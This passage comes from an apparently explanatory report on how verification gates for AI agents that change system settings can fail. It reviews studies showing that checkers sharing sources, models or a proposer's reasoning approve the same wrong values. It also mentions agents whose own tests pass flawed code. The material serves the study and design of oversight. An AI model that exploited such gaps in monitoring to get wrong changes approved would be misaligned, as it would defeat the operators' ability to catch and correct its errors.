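Emirates later put a second laptop in every cockpit that lacked one and required each pilot to calculate the take-off figures independently. This is close to blind recomputation and would probably have exposed the typing error. It wouldn't help if both pilots started from the same wrong weight. The ATSB found that in some other incidents the error came from dispatchers outside the cockpit.

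### A second model or a second source

Zheng and colleagues, who ran the live SQLite experiment, also used a larger simulation to compare the benefit of a second model with that of a second source. They wrote 48 task templates, twelve each for job schedulers, data pipelines, storage systems and access management. Each template defines an action and the conditions that make it safe. Combining each template with ten simulated systems and six fault conditions gave 2,880 scenarios. Two models, with about 8 and 10 billion parameters, proposed the actions.

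The proposer read the system's state through one interface. A checker could read it through another interface that drew on the same upstream data, or from an independent copy that was out of date 10% of the time in most conditions. The model Qwen3-4B always made the first check, using the shared data. Either Qwen3-4B or another model, Phi-4-mini, made the second check, using either the shared data or the independent copy. The gate committed an action only if both checks approved it.

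The table shows what share of the 849 unsafe proposals passed both checks. These proposals came from 16 templates that the researchers had held back for testing.

| Fault condition | One model, shared source | Two models, shared source | One model, independent source added | Two models, independent source added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the proposer's reading out of date | 16.3% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
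| Shared source out of date | 91.5% | 81.7% | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| Data partly updated | 82.7% | 61.5% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
| Unclear whether an earlier write succeeded | 95.0% | 86.2% | 61.3% | 55.0% |
| All sources degraded | 87.4% | 75.3% | 80.5% | 41.4% |
| All conditions together | 74.2% | 62.9% | 33.3% | 22.9% |

Changing the source lowered false approvals by 40.9 percentage points (confidence interval 33.1 to 47.9), and changing the model lowered them by 11.3 points (3.8 to 21.5). Running the same model again on the same data barely helped. A single check approved 75.0% of unsafe proposals, and two checks together approved 74.2%. If the two checks had been independent, they would have approved about 57%.

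The independent copy helped most when only the shared source was out of date. When every source was out of date, the copy was wrong as well, so adding it lowered the same model's false approvals only from 87.4% to 80.5%.

The advantage of a second source doesn't seem to depend on these particular models. The researchers repeated the comparison after replacing the models with simple programs whose own errors were independent by design. Two such checkers still approved 65.9% of unsafe proposals when they shared a source, and 22.8% when one used the independent copy.

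### The price in blocked and deferred work

The lowest figure in the benchmark, 22.9%, makes the combination of two models look better than it is, because Phi-4-mini also rejected 62.8% of the correct proposals when it read the independent copy. The next table therefore includes all scenarios, safe and unsafe.

| Policy | Unsafe | Completed safely | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 44.2% | 55.7% | 0% |
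| One check, shared source | 33.2% | 50.3% | 0% |
| Majority of three checks, same model and source | 33.3% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Two models, shared source | 27.8% | 40.6% | 0% |
| One check, independent source | 16.5% | 45.6% | 0% |
| One model, once on each source | 14.7% | 45.3% | 0% |
| Two models, one on each source | 10.1% | 27.5% | 0% |
| Checks chosen by the age and health of the evidence | 1.9% | 38.2% | 31.4% |
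| Test by the target system, then a check on the independent source | 0.8% | 31.4% | 56.2% |

A single check on the independent source was safer than two models on the shared source, and it completed more work. The safest policy in the table committed unsafe changes in 0.8% of scenarios but deferred 56.2% of scenarios to a person. Zheng and colleagues assumed that people always decide safely, so the true risk would be higher. A company could accept that much deferral for a retention period that changes once a year, but probably not for a setting that changes every hour.

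The gate was still necessary even when the proposer saw the independent evidence and could correct itself. In a subset of 192 unsafe proposals, the proposer had one chance to revise. After it looked at the shared data again, 92.2% were still unsafe, compared with 69.8% after it looked at the independent copy.

These percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts for a real system. The researchers chose the fault rates, almost half of the proposals were unsafe, and the checkers had only about 4 billion parameters. The policy that chose its checks by the age and health of the evidence also depended on having seen similar faults before. The target was at most 5% unsafe changes, but the rate reached 16% and 26% with two kinds of fault missing from the policy's training data.

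A test on financial documents gave the opposite result. It used 960 scenarios built from 240 questions about tables in company reports, taken from the FinQA dataset. The shared table was corrupted and the independent one was correct. Qwen3-4B approved 17% of the wrong answers when it read the corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one. Phi-4-mini rejected every answer. The likely reason is that these small models could not do the calculations reliably, so better data did not help them. An independent source helps only if the checker can interpret it. A stronger checker might benefit, as the main simulation suggests, but the financial test did not include one.

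### Why more reports are not more evidence

The majority of three checks did no better than a single check because all three repeated what one source contained. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, puts this in mathematical terms. Let Θ be the fact in question, such as the unit of the retention field, and let *R* be the reports already received. A further report *Z* adds no evidence if

*I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0,

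where *I* measures how much *Z* reveals about Θ to someone who already knows *R*. Bara calls such a report an epistemic Sybil, after the Sybil attack, in which one participant in a network poses as many.

Suppose that agents produce all their reports *Y* from one piece of evidence *E*. A standard theorem of information theory then gives

*I*(Θ; *Y*) ≤ *I*(Θ; *E*).

Summaries of the engineer's note can't contain more information about the unit than the note does, however many agents write them. The theorem assumes that the agents use no other source, such as manufacturer's documentation that a model learned in training.

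Bara also proves that nobody can reliably work out from the reports alone whether they share an origin. Suppose two reports agree, each is right 70% of the time, and the two possible answers were equally likely beforehand. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability that they are right is still 70%. If the reports are independent, it is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84.5%.

The reports look identical in both cases, so any fixed rule that uses only the reports will be off by at least 7 percentage points in one of the cases.

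Reading a source again isn't always pointless, because the first reader may have misread it. Suppose the source's own error has variance σ² and each reading adds an error with variance ν². If the reading errors are independent, the average of *m* readings has an error variance of

σ² + ν²/*m*.

More readings shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. If the readers tend to make the same errors, with correlation γ, the variance can't fall below σ² + γν² however many readers there are. A second agent that reads the engineer's note might notice that the first misread "30" as "20", but not that the engineer had the unit wrong.

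Bara tested this with a small language model that read invented company memos and calculated total revenue from the figures for three business segments. Across 300 cases, a program combined between 1 and 32 reports on the same memo and gave a range that should have contained the company's true revenue 95% of the time. When the program treated the reports as independent, the range contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time with one report and 26.3% with 32. When it allowed for the shared memo, the rate stayed between 85.0% and 94.0%. After seeing these results, Bara added a version that also allowed for correlated reading errors, and its rate stayed between 94.0% and 95.3%. With 16 reports from 16 different memos, assuming independence made no difference.

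Comparing the wording of reports was a poor way to detect a shared origin. Bara used a program that grouped reports by the similarity of their explanations and used the number of groups as an estimate of the number of sources. Rewriting the explanations in different vocabulary raised the estimate by 1.4 groups on average. Increasing the real number of sources from one to four raised it by only 0.04, which could be due to chance. The rewriting was deliberately artificial, and the whole study used one model and one type of task, so other methods might do better. Still, a gate shouldn't treat different wording in two approvals as a sign that they rest on different evidence.

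### Counting the faults that could mislead enough checkers

He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, offer a way to measure how far a group of checkers depends on shared sources. An operator would proceed as follows:

1. List the faults that could mislead a checker, such as a wrong note or an outdated database. Add one private error for each checker.
2. Record which checkers each fault could reach.
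3. Find the smallest number of faults that together reach as many checkers as the gate needs for approval.

He and Yu define the structural epistemic cut as the smallest number of faults that can together reach enough checkers to meet the gate's approval requirement. Formally, it is the smallest *s* for which *h*(*s*) ≥ *m*, where *m* is the number of approvals the gate needs and *h*(*s*) is the largest number of checkers that any *s* faults can reach together.

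Suppose a gate needs three approvals from five checkers, and the engineer's wrong note is the only shared fault on the list.

| Checkers that use the note | Fewest faults that could reach three checkers |
|---|---|
| Three, four or five | 1 (the note) |
| Two | 2 (the note and one private error) |
| One or none | 3 |

When three of the five checkers rely on the same note and three approvals are enough, the group has no more protection against a wrong source than a single checker. Adding two checkers with their own sources doesn't help if three approvals are still enough, because the three who rely on the note can still approve a wrong value. He and Yu prove that if the required number of approvals stays the same, adding checkers can never raise the number of sources that must be wrong for a wrong value to be approved. Requiring four approvals from the original five checkers would raise that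 number from one to two, as would giving one of the three a different source.

The count depends on which faults the operator lists. If two checkers must both approve and they use different interfaces, the count is 2 when only interface faults are listed. If both interfaces read the same database, adding a database fault lowers the count to 1. Discovering a shared source can never raise the count, so an incomplete list usually makes a group look safer than it is.

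He and Yu also prove that an unsafe change can't pass the gate with fewer faults than the count. The proof assumes that every wrong approval comes from a fault on the list and that the operator has recorded every checker each fault can reach. The proof doesn't give a probability of failure, so a gate that depends on one carefully maintained document may be safer than one that depends on two neglected ones, even though its count is lower.

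Apart from the proofs, the only evidence is a simulation that used random draws in place of checkers. When the three checkers shared a faulty source and two approvals were enough, the simulated group committed 97.3% of unsafe actions if all three had the same model label and 96.8% if the labels differed. When each checker had its own source and one source was faulty, the group committed 6.7%. Because He and Yu programmed how faults spread, these figures show that the program follows the theory but are weak evidence about real models. The single-model group with separate sources had a higher count only because He and Yu left faults of the model itself off the list.

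A set of 120 tasks has been prepared for real models, but no results have been reported yet. In one task, an agent proposes to delete a copy of a database. A monitoring service shows no active queries although three are running, while network traffic and the database's own status report show that the copy is in use. The tasks will test whether checkers that read the correct sources reject proposals like this one.

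### How a checker inherits a misreading

A checker with the right documents can still adopt the proposer's mistake. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, describe how this happens in programming. An agent misunderstands a specification and bases both its program and its tests on the misunderstanding, so the program passes every test even though both are wrong. They argue that a second agent helps only if it doesn't pick up the misunderstanding from the first agent's code, explanation or tests. If the proposer of a retention period adds a test that passes when the field contains 30, a checker that runs the test confirms only that the proposer entered the value it intended.

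In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) measured how strongly a proposed answer influences the model that reviews it. They formed 48 pairs from 12 openly available models. One model answered questions in mathematics, general knowledge, programming and reasoning, and the other read the full answer and either kept or corrected it. The models in each pair then swapped roles.

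One question required counting the prime numbers up to 31. Llama-3.1-8B left out 31 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B, working alone, correctly answered 11. When it reviewed Llama's answer, it wrote down the right upper limit but copied Llama's list, which stopped at 29, and answered 10.

Reviewers often gave a wrong final answer when the first model had answered wrongly, even on questions they could answer correctly alone. In these cases, the final answer was right only 40% of the time when the reviewer was the stronger model and 17% when it was the weaker one. Models that reviewed their own answers kept more than 90% of the right ones, so the loss seems to come from seeing another model's answer rather than from looking a second time. Having both models answer independently and then choosing between the answers was cheaper than review and more accurate, by an average of 4.2 points when the stronger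 model reviewed and 2.7 when the weaker one did.

The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning in those that offered it. The reviewers also had to write a final answer, which isn't quite the same as accepting or refusing a value. Stronger models may resist a wrong answer better.

In Zhou's experiments, judges accepted far fewer wrong answers after committing to answers of their own. But Zhang and Shrestha found that if a model can already see the proposed answer when it commits to its own, its answer still depends on the proposed one. It is therefore safer for the gate to withhold the proposed value than to tell the checker to ignore it.

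### Recording where each fact came from

A gate can detect a shared source only if someone records it. Zheng and colleagues recommend that every tool result include an identifier, the upstream source of the data, the time of observation, and whether the data are complete and the source is working properly. Checks with the same origin should count as one, even if different models made them.

A single value often depends on several facts, so the gate should record the origin of each one. For the retention period, the record might look like this:

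| Fact | Proposer's evidence | Checker's evidence | Separate origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company wants 30 days | Backup policy, version 12 | Backup policy, version 12 | 1 |
| The setting belongs to the production customer database | Original request | Original request | 1 |
| The unit of the field | Engineer's note | Help text, copied from the note | 1 |

The check on the unit is the easiest to improve. If the checker reads the manufacturer's documentation instead of the help text, its answer will differ from the proposer's, and the disagreement between days and hours will be visible. A rehearsal that lists which backups would survive provides a third source. Giving the help text to more checkers would not add another source.

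The length of the period may have no second source, because the policy itself defines the right answer. Any other copy would be either identical or out of date. In that case, the gate can only check that it has the current version. Requiring two sources for every fact would defer changes that no further evidence could settle.

When the origin of some evidence is unknown, He and Yu recommend treating it as shared. This causes some unnecessary deferrals but avoids crediting independence that may not exist. Bara points out that even when records look complete, two documents with different recorded origins may both rely on a third that nobody recorded. The engineer may have taken the wrong unit from a training course that also misled the author of another guide. Records can therefore prove that two checks share a source but can't prove that they don't. In the simulation by Zheng and colleagues,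 the gate received correct information about origins from the start. Tracing origins in a company's real documents would be much harder, because people copy sentences without naming the source.

### What a checker loses without the proposer's reasoning

Withholding the proposer's reasoning prevents the checker from adopting a misreading, but it also hides errors that are visible only in the reasoning. *Trust but Verify* (2026) gives the example of a chemistry derivation with a wrong sign. A checker can find the mistake by asking how each step follows from the one before, even without knowing the right answer. It is less likely to catch an error when the proposer starts from a confident but false belief, since there may be no faulty step.

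If the proposer and checker both believe the same wrong unit, reading the proposer's argument wouldn't help the checker find the error. A storage limit is different because it takes several calculations. If the proposer multiplies 180 backups by 5 gigabytes and gets 90 gigabytes instead of 900, a checker will quickly find the mistake in the working.

Sion and April compared checkers that saw more or less of the first agent's work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services from specifications, along with tests for them. The same model, with no memory of that work, then wrote more tests. The researchers measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests detected, averaged over five runs.

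| Tests written by | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|
| The agent that wrote the program | 85.1% |
| A fresh agent with only the specification | 90.6% |
| A fresh agent with the specification and the program | 93.7% |
| A fresh agent with the specification first and the program later | 95.4% |

The two-stage check did better than the original agent's tests by a statistically significant margin, although there was no difference on 34 of the 46 faults. The comparisons among the fresh agents were exploratory, but they suggest that agents do somewhat better when they can see the program than when they are completely isolated.

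Agents that started in isolation also asked more often about a gap in the specification, a benefit the detection rates don't measure. The researchers had deliberately left some points in one specification open, such as whether an empty request identifier is valid. The agent with only the specification asked about this in three of five runs, and the agent that was shown the program only later asked in all five. The agent that saw the program from the start never asked, perhaps because the program already contained an answer, which made the question easy to overlook. If the description of a retention field is ambiguous, a checker may help most by asking whether the field counts hours or days.

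The study can't show how well a fresh start protects against an inherited misreading, because the original agent understood the specifications and wrote correct programs every time, even though its tests were incomplete.

For critical values, a two-stage check is the best compromise. The checker first works out the value from the sources, and the gate stores its answer. The checker then sees the proposed value and the reasoning behind it. It may now add objections, but it needs a source to withdraw one. In Sion and April's study, the two stages used about 126,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) per run, compared with 67,000 for the first stage alone. This extra processing is modest for a setting that rarely changes.

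The study also supports letting the proposer answer objections. The researchers' testing software had a fault that made many valid tests fail on every program, including correct ones. When the agent that wrote one of the programs received these failures, it correctly replied that the testing software had called the tests without their required inputs, and left its program unchanged.

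## When different models make the same mistake

Two agents can use good, separate sources and still arrive at the same wrong value. Suppose the proposer of the retention period reads the cloud provider's template reference, and the checker reads the provider's user manual. Both documents give the unit as hours, but only once, in a note at the top of a long page. Company policies usually give retention periods in days, so both models assume the field is in days. Neither sees the other's answer, but both answer 30, and the gate finds a match.

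Engineers were studying this kind of coincidence, in programs that people wrote, long before language models existed.

### Programs written by separate teams

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. All the versions then run on the same inputs, and a voting program takes the majority's output. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, any two versions fail together on one input in a million.

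By the 1980s, some critical systems relied on this idea. Swedish State Railways used pairs of programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the two results differed. The Airbus A310 compared the outputs of two programs that controlled its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if they differed by more than a set threshold. Like blind recomputation, these comparisons miss an error if both programs make it.

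Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested how often separately written programs fail on the same input. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

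The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But they failed together much more often than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people who work separately still make the same mistakes in the difficult parts of a problem, such as boundary conditions. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

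Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. The two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described it inaccurately. Forty years later, another team repeated the experiment with AI agents.

### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, which together ran 23 models. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests and went on to the million inputs. More than half of these programs never failed. But 429 inputs each made two or more programs fail, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

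The main cause was the same in all three languages. Two of the conditions in the specification require the program to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them, so the program wrongly concludes that they don't fit. Like the assumption that retention periods are in days, the formula is familiar and often right.

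Some errors came from the specification itself, which allows two ways of measuring a certain angle. The two are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results under the specification's rounding rule. Programs that used Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the angle differently from the reference program and failed on borderline cases. Similarly, two models may misread a vague manual in the same way.

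Using a different agent or language helped surprisingly little. In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. For pairs from the same agent, the figure was 34 out of 52.

Ron and colleagues also tested every group of three programs with majority voting. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they regard as strong evidence that the method is useful. Much of the improvement comes from outvoting one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting therefore protects well against one unusually bad program, but much less well against a mistake that many programs share.

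In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest tasks in five languages, using three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. For each pair of remaining programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected if each program's failures had been spread over the tests at random.

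On average, 65.9% of the pairs for a problem shared significantly more failures than expected. The share rose to 71.8% on edge cases, such as the largest input a task allows. The comparison treats all tests as equally hard, so part of the overlap may arise because some tests are harder than others. This makes little difference for a gate, since a wrong value that is hard for everyone to recognise will get past both agents.

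Asking the models to reason step by step, or to find an unconventional solution, barely changed how often their programs failed together. A differently worded prompt is therefore unlikely to make the checker much more independent of the proposer.

Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand to see whether they shared root causes. In one task, which depended on how values were arranged on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most made the same mistake of using general properties, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignoring the arrangement. So errors that look unrelated can have the same cause. For example, a model that wrongly assumes settings are in days might enter 30 for a retention period and 1 for a daily backup interval, and comparing the numbers would not reveal the connection.

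### What models have in common

AI systems from different companies can still have things in common. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper about AI systems that write and test software, Ghanem (2026) distinguishes six things that two systems may share. The table applies them to the proposer and checker of a retention period.

| What the two agents share | How it could produce the same wrong value |
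|---|---|
| Training data | Both models have learned from documents in which retention is usually in days |
| Base model | Two products built on one model keep its habits |
| Vendor and training procedure | The same training rewards the same kinds of answer |
| Tools and instructions | Both agents use a search tool that returns only the start of each page |
| Method of checking | Both read documents, and neither rehearses the change |
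| Standard of correctness | Both compare the value with a policy that is itself wrong |

Choosing another vendor's model removes the training procedure, and sometimes the base model, as a shared source of mistakes. The training data usually still overlaps, because companies train on much of the same public text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, their wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

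Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, chose the same wrong answer more often. On the larger leaderboard, each of these similarities raised the rate of agreement on wrong answers by about seven percentage points. But some models with no obvious connection also made almost identical errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published relationship between them.

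Shared mistakes are especially important in blind recomputation, where a wrong value passes only if both agents arrive at it. If the checker is also wrong on 10% of the cases the proposer gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those, the false-approval rate is 6%. A numeric field allows far more wrong answers than a multiple-choice question, which should make chance matches rarer. But if the field uses a unit other than days, every agent that applies a 30-day policy and assumes the unit is days will enter the same wrong value, 30.

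It is unclear whether the errors of better models are more or less independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that the strongest models in their programming study had the most distinctive failures, apparently because they avoided simple mistakes that the weaker ones shared. The studies also measured different things, since Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers and Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same test regardless of the output.

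### Two agents on the same tasks

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested pairs of agents on simulated retail and financial work. The agents had to apply refund policies, keep promotions within a cap and check transactions against limits. An ordinary program, rather than another model, checked whether each agent had followed all the strict rules of its task.

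The first agent used Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, and handed its work to a second agent. The researchers changed only the second agent's model and ran 6,000 tasks with each pair. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their counts, show how often the second agent succeeded when the first had failed, and how often it failed when the first had succeeded.

| Second agent's model | Both failed | Expected if independent | Succeeded after a failure | Failed after a success |
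|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 36.3% | 14.6% | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Smaller model, same vendor (Ministral 8B) | 38.2% | 19.9% | 2.8% | 20.8% |
| Other vendor's model (Gemma 3 12B) | 33.1% | 14.0% | 12.7% | 6.0% |

When both agents used the same model, they failed together about two and a half times as often as independent agents would have. When one agent used the other vendor's model instead, they still failed together on 33.1% of tasks. Replacing the model weakened the statistical link between failures, but Bhardwaj and colleagues found no reliable further benefit from also changing the vendor, although they had predicted one before the experiment.

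Some of the joint failures probably occurred because the second agent received faulty work from the first. The researchers therefore also tried arrangements in which the agents never saw each other's output, so failures could not pass from one to the other. In one of them, two agents with the same model both failed on 83% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. With the other vendor's model, this fell to about 64%. These additional tests were smaller and exploratory.

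The table gives a rough idea of what a second model might contribute if it worked out a value for itself. It doesn't give false-approval rates, because neither agent was checking the other. The other vendor's model succeeded on more of the tasks that the first agent had failed, but it also failed on more of those the first agent had done correctly. At a gate, it would therefore catch more wrong values but also block more right ones.

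### What another vendor's model changes

The evidence for using a different vendor's model is weaker than the usual advice suggests. Gorbett and colleagues compared how 15 models judged whether claims were true or false. The models came from five families, had publicly downloadable weights, and ranged from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. To compare families, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer.

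| Measure | Probe | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between errors | Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| | Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims that both models accepted | Mass-mean | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| | Logistic | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With both kinds of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but hardly changed how often the two models accepted the same false claim. With the logistic probe, they did so slightly more often. This rate depends on each model's accuracy as well as on the correlation, and the decrease in correlation accounted for a reduction of only about one percentage point. The rate varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a company can learn more from testing a particular pair than from knowing that its models belong to different families. Among models of similar size, the decrease in correlation was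 no longer statistically significant.

In the programming study, mixing models helped more. Nogueira and colleagues compared the improvement from majority voting with the improvement expected if the programs were independent. Groups of three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the expected improvement, and groups from different models achieved 44%. The least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59%. Changing only the programming language made much less difference than changing the model.

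A less accurate second model can cancel out this benefit. The most reliable mixed pair in the programming study, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, got 97% of tasks right with voting, while GPT-OSS got 98% right on its own. At a gate where both agents must approve, a weak checker can block a good proposer's correct values. In the tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the small Ministral model failed on 20.8% of the tasks that the first agent had done correctly. It also corrected fewer of the first agent's failures than a second copy of the first agent's model did. A checker that refused correct values at that 20.8% rate would block about 2,000 of the 9,800 correct values in the earlier example.

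Improving the first agent reduced joint failures far more than changing the second agent's vendor. In a smaller test, Bhardwaj and colleagues used Grok 4.5 as the first agent and kept Mistral Small as the second. Both agents failed on only 33 of 1,901 tasks (1.7%). If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together on about two tasks. Mistral Small failed every time Grok did, so joint failures were rare only because Grok seldom failed.

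An operator should therefore first look for a checker that is accurate on the company's own critical settings. If two candidates are about equally accurate, the one from another vendor is the better choice. The operator shouldn't give up much accuracy to get a different vendor, or expect a different model to substitute for better evidence. In the previous section's simulated gate, changing the source helped far more than changing the model.

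### Why agreement is weak evidence

When two agents agree, they may both be right or share an error, and the agreement rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases. The next table compares two pairs of agents, in which each agent gets 95% of settings right when working alone. One pair makes independent errors, and the other often fails on the same settings. The table assumes that when both agents are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as on the smaller leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied.

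| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.25% | 93% |
| Only one right | 9.5% | 4% |
| Both wrong | 0.25% | 3% |
| Values agree | 90.4% | 94.8% |
| Wrong values among those that agree | 0.17% | 1.9% |

When the agents with shared errors agree, they are wrong about eleven times as often as the agents without shared errors. They also agree more often, which might make them seem more reliable. An operator who replaced a checker because it disagreed too much with the proposer could easily make the gate less safe.

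The same problem arises when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

A gate that calls in a person only when its agents disagree will miss any error they share. *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a system that sorts network security alerts by severity. One of its two agents was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the other looked up the most similar past cases. Neither was a language model. On 82,332 test records, both agents were wrong 13.4% of the time, compared with an expected 3.8% if their errors had been independent. The agents agreed in 57.2% of the cases the system got wrong.

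These two methods work very differently, but they learned from the same data and used the same features of each record. When the researchers made the random forest slightly more accurate, the agents disagreed less often, and a slightly larger share of the remaining errors occurred while they agreed. Language models may behave differently, but the study shows that two unrelated algorithms can share many errors when they learn from the same examples.

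Gorbett and colleagues developed a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They present a claim and its opposite separately to each model. For the retention field, the claims might be "this field counts hours" and "this field does not count hours". A model that accepts both claims is wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both, they must be wrong about the same one, and the gate can defer the change to a person.

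The test can't detect a consistent misunderstanding. If both models wrongly accept the claim that the field does not count hours and reject the claim that it does, their answers look like correct ones. After adjusting for the models' tendency to answer yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Half of the claims in that test were false, so the share would be much lower for a proposer that is usually right.

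### Measuring shared errors with planted values

None of these studies had models choose or check configuration values. The transaction limits and refund policies in the tasks by Bhardwaj and colleagues come closest, but the agents applied those rules and did not set them. A company that wants to know how many errors its own proposer and checker share has to measure it.

Ghanem proposes comparing how often the checker misses the proposer's own errors with how often it misses errors from elsewhere. For configuration values, the test could work like this:

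1. Collect wrong values that the proposer has produced, including some that the checker approved and an audit later found.
2. Have people plant other wrong values in similar settings, without help from the proposer's model.
3. Mix both groups with right values and send them all to the checker, with no sign of where each came from.
4. Divide the share of the proposer's errors that the checker misses by the share of planted errors that it misses.

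A ratio of 1 means that the checker is equally good at catching the proposer's errors and errors from other sources. A higher ratio suggests that the proposer and checker share blind spots, and a lower one suggests that the checker is better at catching this proposer's errors than others. Including correct values makes it possible to detect a checker that rejects almost everything.

Planted errors should still copy the proposer's mistakes, as advised earlier, if the aim is to estimate how many wrong values will get through. For this comparison, they should be of the same kinds but come from a different source. If a closely related model invents them, the checker may miss them too, and the ratio will be too close to 1.

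The operator should also calculate the ratio separately for each kind of error, as Ghanem recommends. Here are some invented results:

| Kind of error | Proposer's errors missed | Planted errors missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 16 of 40 (40%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 2.0 |
| Slipped digit | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 160 (5%) | 1.0 |
| Both together | 17 of 60 (28%) | 16 of 200 (8%) | 3.5 |

The overall ratio of 3.5 is misleading. It is high partly because wrong units, which are harder to catch, make up two thirds of the proposer's errors but only a fifth of the planted ones. The separate ratios suggest that the two agents share a blind spot about units but not digits. The ratio for digits is very uncertain, however, because the proposer's errors include only one missed digit. The operator would need more examples before relying on it.

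A large number of similar examples may not help much either. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined rule-based programs that mark mathematics answers. A small language model wrote eight answers to each of 24,998 problems. The marking errors within a group of eight had a correlation of 0.53, so eight verdicts were equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones. The errors clustered strongly for answers containing roots, intervals or complicated expressions, but hardly at all for answers containing a unit written in words. Some of the clustering may be due to differences in difficulty between problems.

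Xin's study is about one checker's errors across several answers and doesn't measure errors that two models share, but it is still relevant to test design. Planting 30 in the same retention field eight times would reveal little more than planting it once or twice, so the examples should cover many fields and ways of stating the unit. Likewise, if an agent changes the same setting on eight databases in daily use, a checker that misses the error on one will probably miss it on the others.

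Blind recomputation can be tested more directly. The operator gives both agents the evidence for a set of past decisions with known answers, lets each work out the values alone, and counts how often they produce the same wrong value. The set should include unfamiliar conventions, such as a retention period in hours, a timeout in milliseconds or a percentage that the software expects as a fraction. If both agents enter 30 for a 30-day retention period when the software expects hours, the gate would let that mistake through.

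The operator should repeat the test whenever either model changes, because an update can fix some errors and introduce others. If the agents still share many errors about units after a change of model, a check that doesn't depend on a language model's assumptions about retention periods may be a better remedy than another model. For example, an ordinary program could compare the proposal's unit with the documented one, or a dry run could list which backups would survive.

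## How agent checks compare with human review

A human reviewer may catch a wrong retention period that two agents agree on, because people don't share a language model's training and may know things about the company that no document records. But a reviewer can also approve the wrong value after seeing 30 in both the proposal and the policy.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would give people and agents the same proposals with planted errors, the same documents and about the same amount of time. It would count both false approvals and false rejections.

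Both groups should also face the same share of wrong values, since this share affects how many rejections are needless. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six language models reviewed short programs. If 10% of the programs were faulty, 34.7% of the models' rejections would be of correct code, compared with 12.1% if 30% were faulty. People also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. A realistic test therefore needs a low error rate and many cases, since 1,000 proposals contain only 20 errors if 2% of values are wrong.

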